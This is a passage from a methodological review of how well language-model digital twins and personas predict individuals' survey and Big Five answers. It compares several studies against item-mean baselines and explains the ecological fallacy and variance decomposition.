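*Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for simulating individuals. GPT-4 role-played real people with a wide range of Big Five profiles, and the simulated scores showed "remarkably high" agreement with the people's own questionnaire scores. This team is different from the one that tested models on the BFI-2 in 2024. How impressive the result is depends on what information GPT-4 had about each person.

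### Returning a trait and predicting one

GPT-4 seems to have been given each person's Big Five profile before it answered the personality questions, because the researchers added demographic information "in conjunction with personality" in a second simulation. A model that is told someone is very extraverted and then answers extraversion questions accordingly is repeating the trait rather than predicting it from other information.

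A program doesn't need a language model to reproduce a trait score given in the prompt. If it copies each person's extraversion score into the results, the copied scores have a correlation of 1 with the originals. They also correlate with scores from a different extraversion questionnaire as strongly as the two questionnaires correlate with each other.

Prediction is much harder, even from closely related information. In the human BFI-2 data described earlier, the average correlation between two traits was 0.28, ignoring signs. Suppose that every pair of traits correlates exactly 0.28 once neuroticism is scored as emotional stability. The best linear prediction of one trait from the other four then has

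R² = (4 × 0.28²) / (1 + 3 × 0.28) = 0.17,

which is a correlation of 0.41 with people's real scores. The same 0.41 would be a very good result for a model that had to predict the trait and a very poor one for a model that already knew it.

Testing whether a model reproduces the personality profile it was given is still useful to researchers who want simulated people with assigned personalities, because the model has to turn the profile into plausible answers to specific items. GPT-4's answers were more internally consistent than those of the people it played and had a clearer factor structure, as would be expected if a single profile determines every answer. Its role-playing became less robust as the roles grew more complex.

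Adding demographic information changed how closely the simulated scores matched people's own scores on some traits, and it made the simulated scores better at predicting outcomes outside the questionnaire. This may be because the simulated personality scores partly reflect demographics. Suppose an outcome correlates 0.20 with a trait and 0.30 with age, and the trait and age are unrelated. A simulated score that reproduces the trait perfectly will correlate 0.20 with the outcome. If the model instead produces the trait plus 0.3 times age (both standardised), the score's correlation with the trait falls to 0.96, but its correlation with the outcome rises to 0.28 because the score now also reflects age.

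### Ninety-one constructs from five scores

Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, tested how much Big Five scores help a model predict a person's other characteristics. After 177 people completed a questionnaire measuring 91 psychological constructs, GPT-4o simulated each of them twice, once from demographics alone and once from demographics plus Big Five scores. For constructs outside the Big Five, these scores are only indirect evidence of how the person answered.

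| Measure | Effect of adding the Big Five scores |
|---|---|
| Averages of the constructs | slightly closer to the human averages |
| Spread | much less compressed |
| Similarity between each person and their simulation | slightly better |
| Across-person correlations | modestly better |
| Typical size of the errors | better mainly after averaging several simulations of each person |

Stojanov concludes that the simulations approximate some of the average patterns but "only modestly reproduce individual differences". The last row of the table looks odd, since one would expect better correlations to bring smaller errors. But a wider spread can cancel the benefit. If the human scores have a variance of 1, the simulated scores have the same mean and a standard deviation of s, and the two correlate r, then

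mean squared error = 1 + s² − 2rs.

The next table applies this formula to made-up values. In its last row, half of the simulated variance is random variation between runs, and the researcher averages ten runs per person.

| Simulation | Spread ratio | Across-person correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| Demographics and Big Five, one run | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
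| Demographics and Big Five, ten runs averaged | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.92 |

The richer persona improves the spread and the correlation but increases the error. Averaging then reverses the trade-off described earlier for random draws, reducing the error and raising the correlation but losing some of the regained spread.

Giving everyone the human average has a squared error of 1. A simulation's squared error, 1 + s² − 2rs, is greater than 1 whenever its spread ratio s is more than twice its correlation r. For example, a simulation with a correlation of 0.2 does worse than the human average if its spread ratio is above 0.4.

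### Nineteen new studies

The largest test of digital twins is the mega-study by Peng and colleagues. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 sample took part in 19 new preregistered studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of false news. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each participant's earlier answers to more than 500 questions and had it complete the same studies.

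Those earlier questions included 279 from personality tests, so a large part of the model's input was about personality. The outcomes, however, were mostly attitudes, judgements and intentions.

| Persona | Accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full (all earlier answers) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics (14 facts) | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

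The difference in accuracy between full and demographic personas is not statistically significant. The full personas did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which explains about 4% of the variance. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and significantly so for 97, so the twins nearly always contained some information about which people would score higher.

A model with no personal information reaches 0.080 because, in some of the studies, different participants saw different versions of a question, and both humans and models responded to the difference. Some of the 0.197 may come from the same effect.

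Correlation can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. For one outcome, participants rated how much they felt a lack of control, after some of them had written about such an experience. Using full personas instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins' ratings reflected quite well which participants felt less in control, but were hardly closer to the real ratings. Peng and colleagues chose this example because the contrast is unusually sharp.

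In the same study, what people wrote about their experiences was more similar to their own twin's text than to a randomly chosen twin's, so this result also passes the swapping test described in the previous section.

The twins' average also differed from the human average, by 0.352 standard deviations across the 164 outcomes, and the difference was significant for 105 of them. Peng and colleagues liken this error to that of a survey of about ten people, which is slightly generous to the twins. The average of n people is expected to miss the true average by about 0.8/√n standard deviations, which equals 0.352 when n is about five.

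The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the outcomes, but probably still too much to predict individuals well. At temperature 0, the average correlation was 0.232, and *Item-Mean Surrogates* puts the median spread ratio at 0.63, well over twice the correlation. By the rule above, predicting the human average for everyone would typically have given less squared error than using the twins' answers, even if the twins' own averages had been right.

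Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data, but the ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 gave the best results overall. Centaur, which other researchers trained on data from psychology experiments, did worse.

Correlations tended to be higher for outcomes related to personality, conflict or helping others, and lower for political ones. They were also lower where one answer was clearly more socially desirable. The overall correlation of 0.197 may therefore understate how well the same twins could predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire.

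### Five distortions, and how strong the evidence is

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins misrepresent people. The first two are insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins stay too close to what the model would answer for anyone, and stereotyping by demographics. For both, the main evidence is a comparison of average distances between sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

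- from full twins to twins with only demographics: 0.132
- from full twins to the model with no persona: 0.175
- from full twins to the real people: 0.252

These distances don't show that the model made poor use of the data. If the best possible linear prediction from a persona has a correlation of R with people's real answers, its mean squared distance is R² from the overall average and 1 − R² from the real answers, again with a human variance of 1. The prediction is therefore closer to the average than to the real people unless R is above 0.71. Almost no correlations in this field are that high, so even an ideal twin would look insufficiently individuated by this test. The comparison with demographic twins has a similar weakness, because both sets of answers come from the same model and draw on the same 14 facts.

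To separate the effect of the model from that of the data, Peng and colleagues took the 106 outcomes with the most participants and trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning model, on some people's answers to predict everyone else's. Even with full personas as input and 650 people in the training set, its predictions correlated with people's actual answers at below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no human answers to the new questions, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people.

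This suggests that the 500 earlier answers contain fairly little information about how people would respond in the new studies. A sample of 650 is small for learning from hundreds of variables, so the true limit may be somewhat higher. The twins did less well on accuracy, matching XGBoost trained on only about 75 people. Unlike the twins, XGBoost can learn the right average for each outcome from its training data.

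One of the individual studies, on government regulation of hidden fees, provides better evidence of stereotyping. Liberal participants favoured regulation more than conservative participants did, and this difference was larger among their simulated twins.

The third distortion is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Uneven training data is one possible cause. The moderates may also be easier to predict because they give less extreme answers, which are closer to almost any guess.

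The other two distortions concern the content of the answers. The twins viewed people and technology more favourably than their human counterparts did. For instance, they were more likely to believe that people are fair and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. They were also too rational and too well informed, answering factual questions almost perfectly.

Two studies tested the default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option. The human participants showed the effect in a new scenario about green energy but not in a classic one about organ donation. Their simulated twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and none for green energy, apparently reflecting the published literature rather than the participants.

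### Half of the answers right in a Dutch panel

Jia, Sharma and colleagues used newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) to predict answers that people gave later. The LISS panel has core surveys, which repeat the same questions on subjects such as health, politics and personality, and one-off surveys on particular topics. In one task, the models predicted a person's answers to the 2023 core surveys using 34 background facts and information from that person's earlier one-off surveys. They did not receive the person's earlier answers to the core personality survey, so they could not simply repeat them. In a second task, they used core surveys to predict answers to one-off surveys. Each task covered 500 people.

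The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The profile is a summary that GPT-5.4 wrote from the earlier answers, and the last row adds the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new questions. The distance measures how much the simulated and human distributions of answers to each question differ, and 0 means they are identical.

| Information about the person | Exact matches, core | Distance, core | Exact matches, one-off | Distance, one-off |
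|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 | 44.5% | 0.537 |
| Background | 50.7% | 0.375 | 44.6% | 0.416 |
| Background and profile | 52.1% | 0.338 | 45.5% | 0.407 |
| Background, profile and related answers | 53.1% | 0.306 | 45.2% | 0.399 |

Personal information brought the simulated distributions much closer to the human ones, but it raised the rate of exact matches by only about five percentage points in the core surveys and by one point or less in the one-off surveys. More than half of the gain in the core surveys came from the background facts. Gemini had the best result of the three models, at 53.6%.

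Much of the improvement in the distributions probably comes simply from giving the model 500 different personas instead of one repeated prompt. Using different personas also widened the spread in Carpi and De Vincenzo's study.

Jia and colleagues also sorted people into groups with similar answers, did the same with the simulations, and checked whether the same people ended up together. On an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.4 and Gemini scored 0.00 with every type of persona in the core surveys. Claude's best score was 0.13. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures, also close to zero.)

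Personality, social integration and leisure were among the subjects where the simulated distributions were furthest from the human ones. The match was closer for family, politics and religion. Jia and colleagues suggest that answers on these three subjects depend on stable facts and values that the persona is likely to contain, while answering personality questions requires people to assess themselves.

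The researchers did not compare the models with always guessing the most common answer, because you need human answers to know which one is most common. That is reasonable for a survey nobody has run yet, but it leaves open whether 53% is better than a guess that ignores individuals. The models did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people who usually give common answers, and guessing the most common answer also works best in those cases. Within each demographic group, they chose the people with the most answers on file, so the results may be somewhat better than for a typical panel member.

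### A much higher correlation in a German panel

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the strongest correlations. The researchers simulated 500 participants from the 2023 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, using three models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The fullest personas contained 38 demographic facts and the answers to 728 other questions. The models then predicted those participants' answers to 183 questions that the researchers had held back.

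The table shows the results when the models reasoned before answering and the persona was a list of questions and answers. The correlations leave out questions whose answers have no natural order.

| Model | Accuracy, demographics | Accuracy, everything | Correlation, demographics | Correlation, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.717 | 0.767 | 0.299 | 0.590 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.748 | 0.788 | 0.362 | 0.502 |
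| Ministral 3 14B | 0.684 | 0.756 | 0.265 | 0.491 |

With no persona, Qwen's accuracy was 0.65 to 0.66. Gemma was the most accurate model, but Qwen was better at predicting who would score higher than whom. The figures of 0.788 and 0.590 are the best results from 60 combinations of model, persona and settings, so they are probably slightly too high.

A correlation of 0.590 is three times the average in the mega-study. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German panel contains more information about individuals per question than Twin-2K-500 does. This may be true, but they also predicted answers to very different questions. Despite the paper's title, only seven of the 183 questions were about attitudes, values or personality, while 41 were about migration and integration, 30 about housing and household equipment, 27 about employment, and 22 about income, taxes and social security.

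Facts about a person's circumstances tend to follow from one another. Someone's job and working hours are a good guide to their income, and whether they were born in Germany determines the answers to many questions about integration. The researchers removed near-duplicate questions, but they chose the 183 at random from the same survey wave, so the persona will often include facts closely related to the question. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about new subjects in new studies. The spread of the simulated answers also fits this explanation. The three models' spread ratios averaged 0.99, 0.88 and 1.07, and simulated answers can more easily vary as much as people's do when the persona nearly determines each answer.

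The format of the persona also affected accuracy. Replacing a written summary with the original questions and answers raised average accuracy by 6.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.2 for Ministral, but only 0.8 for Qwen. The summaries lost detail. For example, one participant chose the lowest of six options when asked whether she gets annoyed when others take her attention away, but her summary recorded only that she does not. Peng and colleagues, however, found that a summary worked about as well as the full answers, perhaps because theirs kept numerical scores and showed how each person ranked against others.

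### What the models knew and what they had to answer

| Study | What the model received | What it answered | Result for individuals | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Big Five profile, sometimes with demographics | Big Five questions | very high agreement | personality, mostly returned |
| Stojanov | demographics, with or without Big Five scores | 91 psychological constructs | modest correlations | a wide range of psychological constructs |
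| Peng and colleagues | over 500 earlier answers | 164 outcomes in new studies | correlation 0.197, accuracy 0.748 | mostly attitudes, judgements and intentions |
| Jia and colleagues | background and earlier answers | later surveys | up to 53.6% exact matches | mixed, including personality |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | up to 766 answers | other questions in the same survey | correlation up to 0.590, accuracy up to 0.788 | mostly circumstances |

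The accuracies and exact matches in this table aren't comparable across studies, because they depend heavily on the questions and the number of answer options. The across-person correlations are easier to compare. Simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews reached 0.56 on the Big Five, and those that Liu and colleagues built from 20 Big Five answers reached 0.37 to 0.44 on nine other psychological scales.

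The correlation is generally higher when the model's information is closer to the question. It is highest when that information includes the trait itself, fairly high when it consists of related facts or a long conversation about the person's life, and low when the model predicts reactions to an unfamiliar study. The studies also used different models and measured outcomes with different reliability, since a trait score contains less random error than a single rating.

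The correlation between digital twins and the people they are built from varies by outcome, even when the model and the personas stay the same. In the mega-study, it averaged 0.197 over all outcomes but reached 0.555 for feeling a lack of control, so a single correlation is a poor guide to how well the twins would predict a particular trait.

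## Why a match with the group can leave individuals unpredicted

Several of the simulations described so far got differences between groups roughly right but matched individuals poorly. This is largely because people within a group usually differ from one another far more than the groups' averages do.

### What a group difference reveals about one person

Suppose two equally large groups differ by half a standard deviation on extraversion, and a model gives every person the exact average of their group. Set the variance within each group to 1 and call the gap between the averages d. Each average then lies d/2 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is d²/4. The correlation between predicted and real scores is the square root of the between-group share of the total variance:

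r = √[(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)] = d / √(d² + 4).

For d = 0.5, r is 0.24, so predicting individual scores from the exact group difference explains only about 6% of their variance. The last column below assumes normally distributed scores.

| Gap in standard deviations | Correlation with individual scores | Variance explained | Chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one |
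|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 1% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 6% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 14% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 20% | 76% |

Even the 0.99-standard-deviation gap in TIPI openness scores between Americans and South Koreans would leave about 80% of the variance in those scores unexplained in a sample with equal numbers from each country.

If a model doubles the gap between the two groups' averages, its predictions still correlate 0.24 with people's real scores, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. The correlation between the groups' simulated and real averages doesn't reveal the exaggeration either. With two groups, it is exactly 1 whenever the model gives the right group the higher average, because any two points lie on a straight line.

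### Robinson's warning

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) describes a similar problem in sociology, using 1930 US census data on race and illiteracy. Among people aged ten and over, 16.3% of Black Americans and 2.7% of white Americans were illiterate. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. But the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across nine regions of the country.

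For immigrants, even the sign of the correlation differed between individuals and regions. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States (9.9% against 3.1%), which gives an individual correlation of 0.118. Across the nine regions the correlation was −0.619, so regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. This could happen if immigrants mostly settled where the rest of the population was well educated.

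You can't work out the individual correlation from the regional percentages because they contain only totals. Knowing how many immigrants and how many illiterate people live in a region doesn't tell you how many people are both. Researchers now call the mistake of inferring individual relationships from group averages the ecological fallacy. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939 and the name to a 1958 paper by the sociologist Hanan Selvin. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026), a study of data generated by language models, cites Robinson's warning.

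Robinson also gave the formula that links the two levels. Rearranged, it is

r(all) = ηx × ηy × r(averages) + √(1 − ηx²) × √(1 − ηy²) × r(within),

where ηx² and ηy² are the shares of the variance in x and y that lie between groups. To apply it to a simulated questionnaire, let x be the simulated answers and y the human ones, and treat each item as a "region" that contains everyone's answers to it. Then r(averages) is the item-mean correlation, and r(within) is roughly the average across-person correlation. The two are separate terms, so a high value of one does not imply a high value of the other.

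The comparison with Robinson has limits. The sociologists Robinson criticised used regional data because they had no data on individuals. Researchers who use participant-matched personas have each person's answers, so they can calculate both the group-level and individual-level correlations. Robinson's regions also contained different people, whereas the same people usually answer every item of a questionnaire, so simulation studies can also report a within-person profile correlation, which has no counterpart in the census example.

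### The average answer and the deviation from it

Ahn, Mao and Lee applied this separation to digital twins and other simulated respondents in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They split each answer into the item mean and the person's deviation from it. If people average 3.5 on an item and someone answers 5, their deviation is 1.5.

One way to test whether a model predicts how individuals deviate from the average is to subtract each item's human mean from both the human and the simulated answers, correlate the remainders across all person-item pairs, and square the result. A model that predicts the average human answer for everyone gets a score of 0, however accurately it predicts that average.

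They did this for four public datasets, using predictions from the original researchers' models:

- The mega-study by Peng and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 and full personas at temperature 0. The analysis covers 133 items and 1,728 people.
- Twin-2K-500, with GPT-4.1-mini, covering 49 items and 2,057 people.
- The American National Election Studies (ANES), with the GPT-3 answers that Argyle and colleagues generated for four items on political attitudes.
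- SocSci210, a collection of 210 social-science experiments. The model is Socrates, a version of the openly available Qwen2.5-14B that other researchers had trained on 170 of the studies. Ahn and colleagues tested it on the other 40.

In the mega-study, the item-mean correlation was 0.774, so the model predicted fairly well which items get high answers. The next table shows how well it and the other models predicted individuals' answers. The baseline predicts that each person will give the average of other participants' answers to the same item.

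| Dataset | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, item-mean baseline | Variance in deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

In all four datasets, a prediction that uses no information about the person is more accurate than the model. This makes the 88% from Twin-2K-500 less impressive. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of that evaluation, the twins reach 89.0% of the participants' retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer to each item reaches 92.6%.

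The within-person profile correlation gives the same result. In the mega-study it averaged 0.350 for the twins and 0.415 for the baseline.

The baseline needs human answers to the same questions, as do the copula and the decision trees described earlier, so it can't replace a language model for a new survey. But it shows that accuracies of this size are not evidence of knowledge about individuals. Few researchers have compared their results with such a baseline. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that present language models favourably as substitutes for human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of those six reported an item-mean baseline. The 52 papers are not a random sample of the field, however.

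The ANES result is the best of the four, but it depends on two items. GPT-3 explained 21% of the variance in political ideology and 19% in party identification, compared with 5% for interest in politics and 0.05% for patriotism. Party and ideology predict each other well, and the backstories included this kind of information.

These small percentages are not due to chance alone. Ahn and colleagues ran a larger version of the swapping test, in which they reassigned the mega-study twins' answers at random among the participants of each study 10,000 times. The variance explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.036%.

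### How much of a deviation is stable

Twin-2K-500 participants answered the 49 items twice, typically about four weeks apart, so researchers can measure how much of a deviation people repeat.

Ahn and colleagues call the part of a deviation that both occasions share "stable signal" and the rest "noise". If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the two answers have only the stable signal in common. Their correlation, after subtracting the item means, is then

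r(retest) = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance).

The result was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable. No prediction made without knowledge of the second occasion can explain more than that. The twins' 5.3% is about 9% of this ceiling. (If people remembered some of their first answers and repeated them, the true ceiling is a little lower.)

The stable signal has two parts as well. Some people give higher answers than others on most items, and Ahn and colleagues call a person's average stable deviation the "person signal". The "person-by-item signal" is whatever stable deviation remains on a particular item. Someone may like jazz more than most people do and coriander less, for example. The full split is

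answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise.

For the person who answered 5 to an item with a mean of 3.5, the numbers might be 5 = 3.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.4.

In Twin-2K-500, the person signal accounts for 6.4% of the variance in deviations, the person-by-item signal for 54.8% and noise for 38.8%. People therefore differ on these questions mostly in ways specific to each question. The next table shows how much of each of the two stable signals can be predicted from the twin and from the person's own first answer to the same item, which the model never saw.

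| Part | Share of variance in deviations | Recovered from the person's first answer | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |

The twins did relatively well on the small part and poorly on the large one. In the mega-study, they recovered an estimated 9% of the person-by-item signal. This estimate is rougher because participants answered those questions only once, so Ahn and colleagues assumed that the stable share was 61.2% there too. If it were only 40%, the twins would have recovered about 16%.

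### What a one-point difference is worth

A squared correlation of 4.4% in the mega-study corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, and the median spread ratio there is 0.63. Together these two numbers show how to read a difference between two twins. The expected difference between the real people, for each point of difference between their twins, is the slope of a regression of human on simulated answers:

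slope = correlation / spread ratio = 0.21 / 0.63 = 0.33.

If one person's twin answers 4 and another's answers 3, the best guess is that the first person's own answer is a third of a point higher than the second's. But if human answers to the item are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.2, the person whose twin answered 4 has only about a 58% chance of giving the higher answer. These figures are calculated from a pooled correlation and a median, so they may be quite different for a particular item.

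A researcher would have to stretch the differences between twins by a factor of about 1.6 to match the human spread, but shrink them to a third of their original size to minimise the squared error for individuals.

The twins' squared error is 1.13 times that of predicting the item mean for everyone, according to the formula given earlier and ignoring errors in the averages. Shrinking the differences between twins to a third of their present size would lower this ratio to 0.96, so the personal information would reduce error by about 4% compared with the item mean.

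### Newer models and fine-tuning

Changing the model did not help much on this measure either. Ahn and colleagues give these figures for the mega-study with full personas:

| Model | Temperature | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 4.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | default | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | default | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | default | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | default | 2.8% |
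| GPT-5 | default | 2.2% |

Part of GPT-4.1's lead comes from its temperature setting. At the default temperature, it is about level with DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Twin-2K-500, Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the original twins, at 6.2% compared with 5.3%. All these models date from 2025, so the figures do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) had a more surprising effect. Ahn and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with their original versions on the same people and items. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned the first, a GPT-4.1, and Toubia and colleagues had fine-tuned the second, a GPT-4.1-mini, on 500 personas.

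| Measure | Mega-study, before | Mega-study, after | Twin-2K-500, before | Twin-2K-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median spread ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Item-mean correlation | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means (0–100 scale) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered (% of variance in deviations) | 4.3 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

Fine-tuning made the spread more like that of real people but made the predictions of individuals worse, so most of the added variation was unrelated to how those people differ. A researcher who judged the mega-study twins by their spread would have preferred the fine-tuned version. These attempts at fine-tuning were fairly simple, and Peng and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned model was worse at following instructions. Better training might avoid some of these problems.

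The results for SocSci210 also suggest that what Socrates learned about individuals in one set of studies was of little use in others. One version of Socrates explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in the 170 studies used to train it, but only 0.7% in the 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.5% in the first set and 1.8% in the second.

### Four possible causes

**Human inconsistency** accounts for some of the gap. In Twin-2K-500, the twins left 94.7% of the variance in deviations unexplained. Noise makes up 38.8 percentage points of that, or about 41%. The remaining 59% is stable, so inconsistency can't be the main reason for the poor predictions on these items.

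**The personas may lack the relevant facts.** The twins' success varied greatly with the subject of the question. The table shows the person-by-item signal for three groups of Twin-2K-500 items, as a percentage of the variance in deviations within each group.

| Questions | Items | Person-by-item signal | Recovered from the person's first answer | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
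| Own support for ten policies | 10 | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support for the same policies | 10 | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| All others | 29 | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The personas include party and political ideology, which are clearly relevant to a person's views on policy. The other 29 items come from classic experiments on judgement, and it is hard to see which of a person's earlier answers would predict their responses. The twins recovered almost nothing on these items, although people's answers were about as specific to the question as on the policy items. Ahn and colleagues note that this comparison can't show whether the information was missing or the model failed to use it.

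Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, also reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500 and found that twins could reproduce average effects yet contain little information about who differed from the average. Ahn and colleagues put the median correlation with individuals in that work at 0.028. Many of the tasks had no obvious connection to the personas, so Wang, Hunt and colleagues added a study where party membership should matter, on how members of one American party think the other party sees them. Richer personas and newer models improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers a researcher would need.

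The German panel, whose personas often contained closely related facts, is the main exception to these weak results. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted its questions by how well Qwen 3 answered them with no persona. Going from demographics to the full persona raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of questions, where a typical answer was often wrong, and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. Language models can therefore distinguish individuals when the prompt contains relevant facts.

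**The models may fail to use information that the records contain.** To test how much an ordinary statistical method could extract from the same records, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small so that it can handle hundreds of inputs. For each item, they trained it on some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict the other participants' deviations.

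| Dataset | Language model | Ridge regression | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 4.4% | 9.0% | 61.2% (assumed) |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 15.4% | 61.2% |

The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much information about individuals as the twins' answers reflect, so missing facts can't fully explain the shortfall. But the regression, like XGBoost, learned from other participants how each earlier answer relates to the new question, whereas the language model had to infer this from its general training. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in those inferred relationships rather than from overlooking parts of the persona.

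Even the regression explained only a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500. The records probably lack the information needed to predict much of the rest, as XGBoost's weak results in the mega-study also suggested.

**Stereotyped cues** are the hardest cause to assess. In the mega-study, personas with only 14 demographic facts recovered 3.1 points of person-by-item signal, most of the 4.3 points that full personas recovered. This fits the view of Peng and colleagues that twins rely too heavily on demographics, but it would also happen if demographics were the most useful part of the persona for these questions.

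Giving too much weight to a valid cue lowers the correlation only a little. Suppose an answer has a correlation of 0.3 with each of two unrelated facts about a person. The best prediction weights the facts equally and has a correlation of 0.42 with the answer. If a model gives one fact three times the weight of the other, the correlation falls to 0.38, and if it ignores the second fact, to 0.30. Stereotyping can badly distort the differences between groups, as it did for the attitude questions in the European Social Survey. But the correlation with individuals would fall very far only if a model ignored many useful facts or relied on wrong cues.

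These results rule out human inconsistency alone, missing facts alone, and a general inability to represent individuals as explanations. They do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from misused information, wrong assumptions or stereotypes.

### From single items to trait scores

Hardly any of this evidence concerns answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Twin-2K-500 included those answers in the personas and did not repeat the questions. Applying the split to personality scores is therefore an inference, and there is good reason to expect the proportions to differ for them.

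The person signal in Twin-2K-500 is small partly because the items have little in common. It reflects a tendency to give high answers to unrelated questions. The items of a trait scale are meant to measure the same thing, so a person's deviations on them should be much more consistent once the reverse-worded items are reverse-scored.

Averaging several items increases the proportion of variance that comes from the trait they share. Suppose that 30% of the variance in a single extraversion item comes from the trait, 30% is stable but specific to the item, and 40% is noise. In the average of 12 such items, the trait variance stays the same size, while the other two parts shrink to a twelfth.

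| Part | Share in one item | Share in a 12-item score |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | 30% | 84% |
| Stable but specific to the item | 30% | 7% |
| Noise | 40% | 9% |

A model that captured a third of the trait part and nothing else would correlate 0.32 with answers to one item but 0.53 with the trait score. A model can therefore predict traits moderately well even if it predicts single answers weakly.

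The interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues fit this expectation. Simulated and actual Big Five scores correlated at 0.56 across people, which corresponds to 31% of the variance. The retest correlation was 0.86, so by the same calculation that gave 9% for the Twin-2K-500 items, the simulations captured about 36% of the stable variance. Peng and colleagues also found higher correlations for outcomes related to personality. But Park and colleagues used a newer model and two-hour interviews, so the difference between 9% and 36% can't be attributed to trait scores alone.

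A direct test would need people who answered a Big Five questionnaire twice and digital twins built without the first set of answers. Park and colleagues' interview simulations meet both conditions, but Peng and colleagues report that the data are not public.

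## What richer personal information and correction with human data change

The personas for Toubia and colleagues' digital twins included each participant's Big Five answers, so the twins couldn't be tested on predicting those answers. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) removed the answers from the same Twin-2K-500 records and had four models (Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus) predict them.

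### Relevant answers against full records

The researchers varied the information they gave the models about each person. The smallest personas contained only demographics, or only the person's responses to 17 judgement and pricing tasks. Larger ones added psychological scales, which Zhang and Ma had sorted by how strongly they correlate with the Big Five. The table shows the range across the four models, averaged over the 44 BFI items.

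| Information about the person | Across-person correlation, single items | Within-person profile correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.44 to 0.51 |
| Demographics only | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| Demographics and tasks | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| The same, plus scales correlating below 0.3 | 0.14 to 0.21 | 0.49 to 0.54 |
| The same, plus scales correlating below 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.51 to 0.58 |
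| The same, plus scales correlating above 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.48 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Everything except the Big Five answers | 0.38 to 0.49 | 0.57 to 0.64 |

The strongly related scales did nearly as well as the full record, and slightly better than it for gpt-oss-120b. Adding the tasks to the demographics helped none of the models. So the relevance of the information mattered much more than its amount. But sorting scales by their correlation with the Big Five requires human data on both, and a researcher with a new questionnaire would have to guess which earlier answers are relevant.

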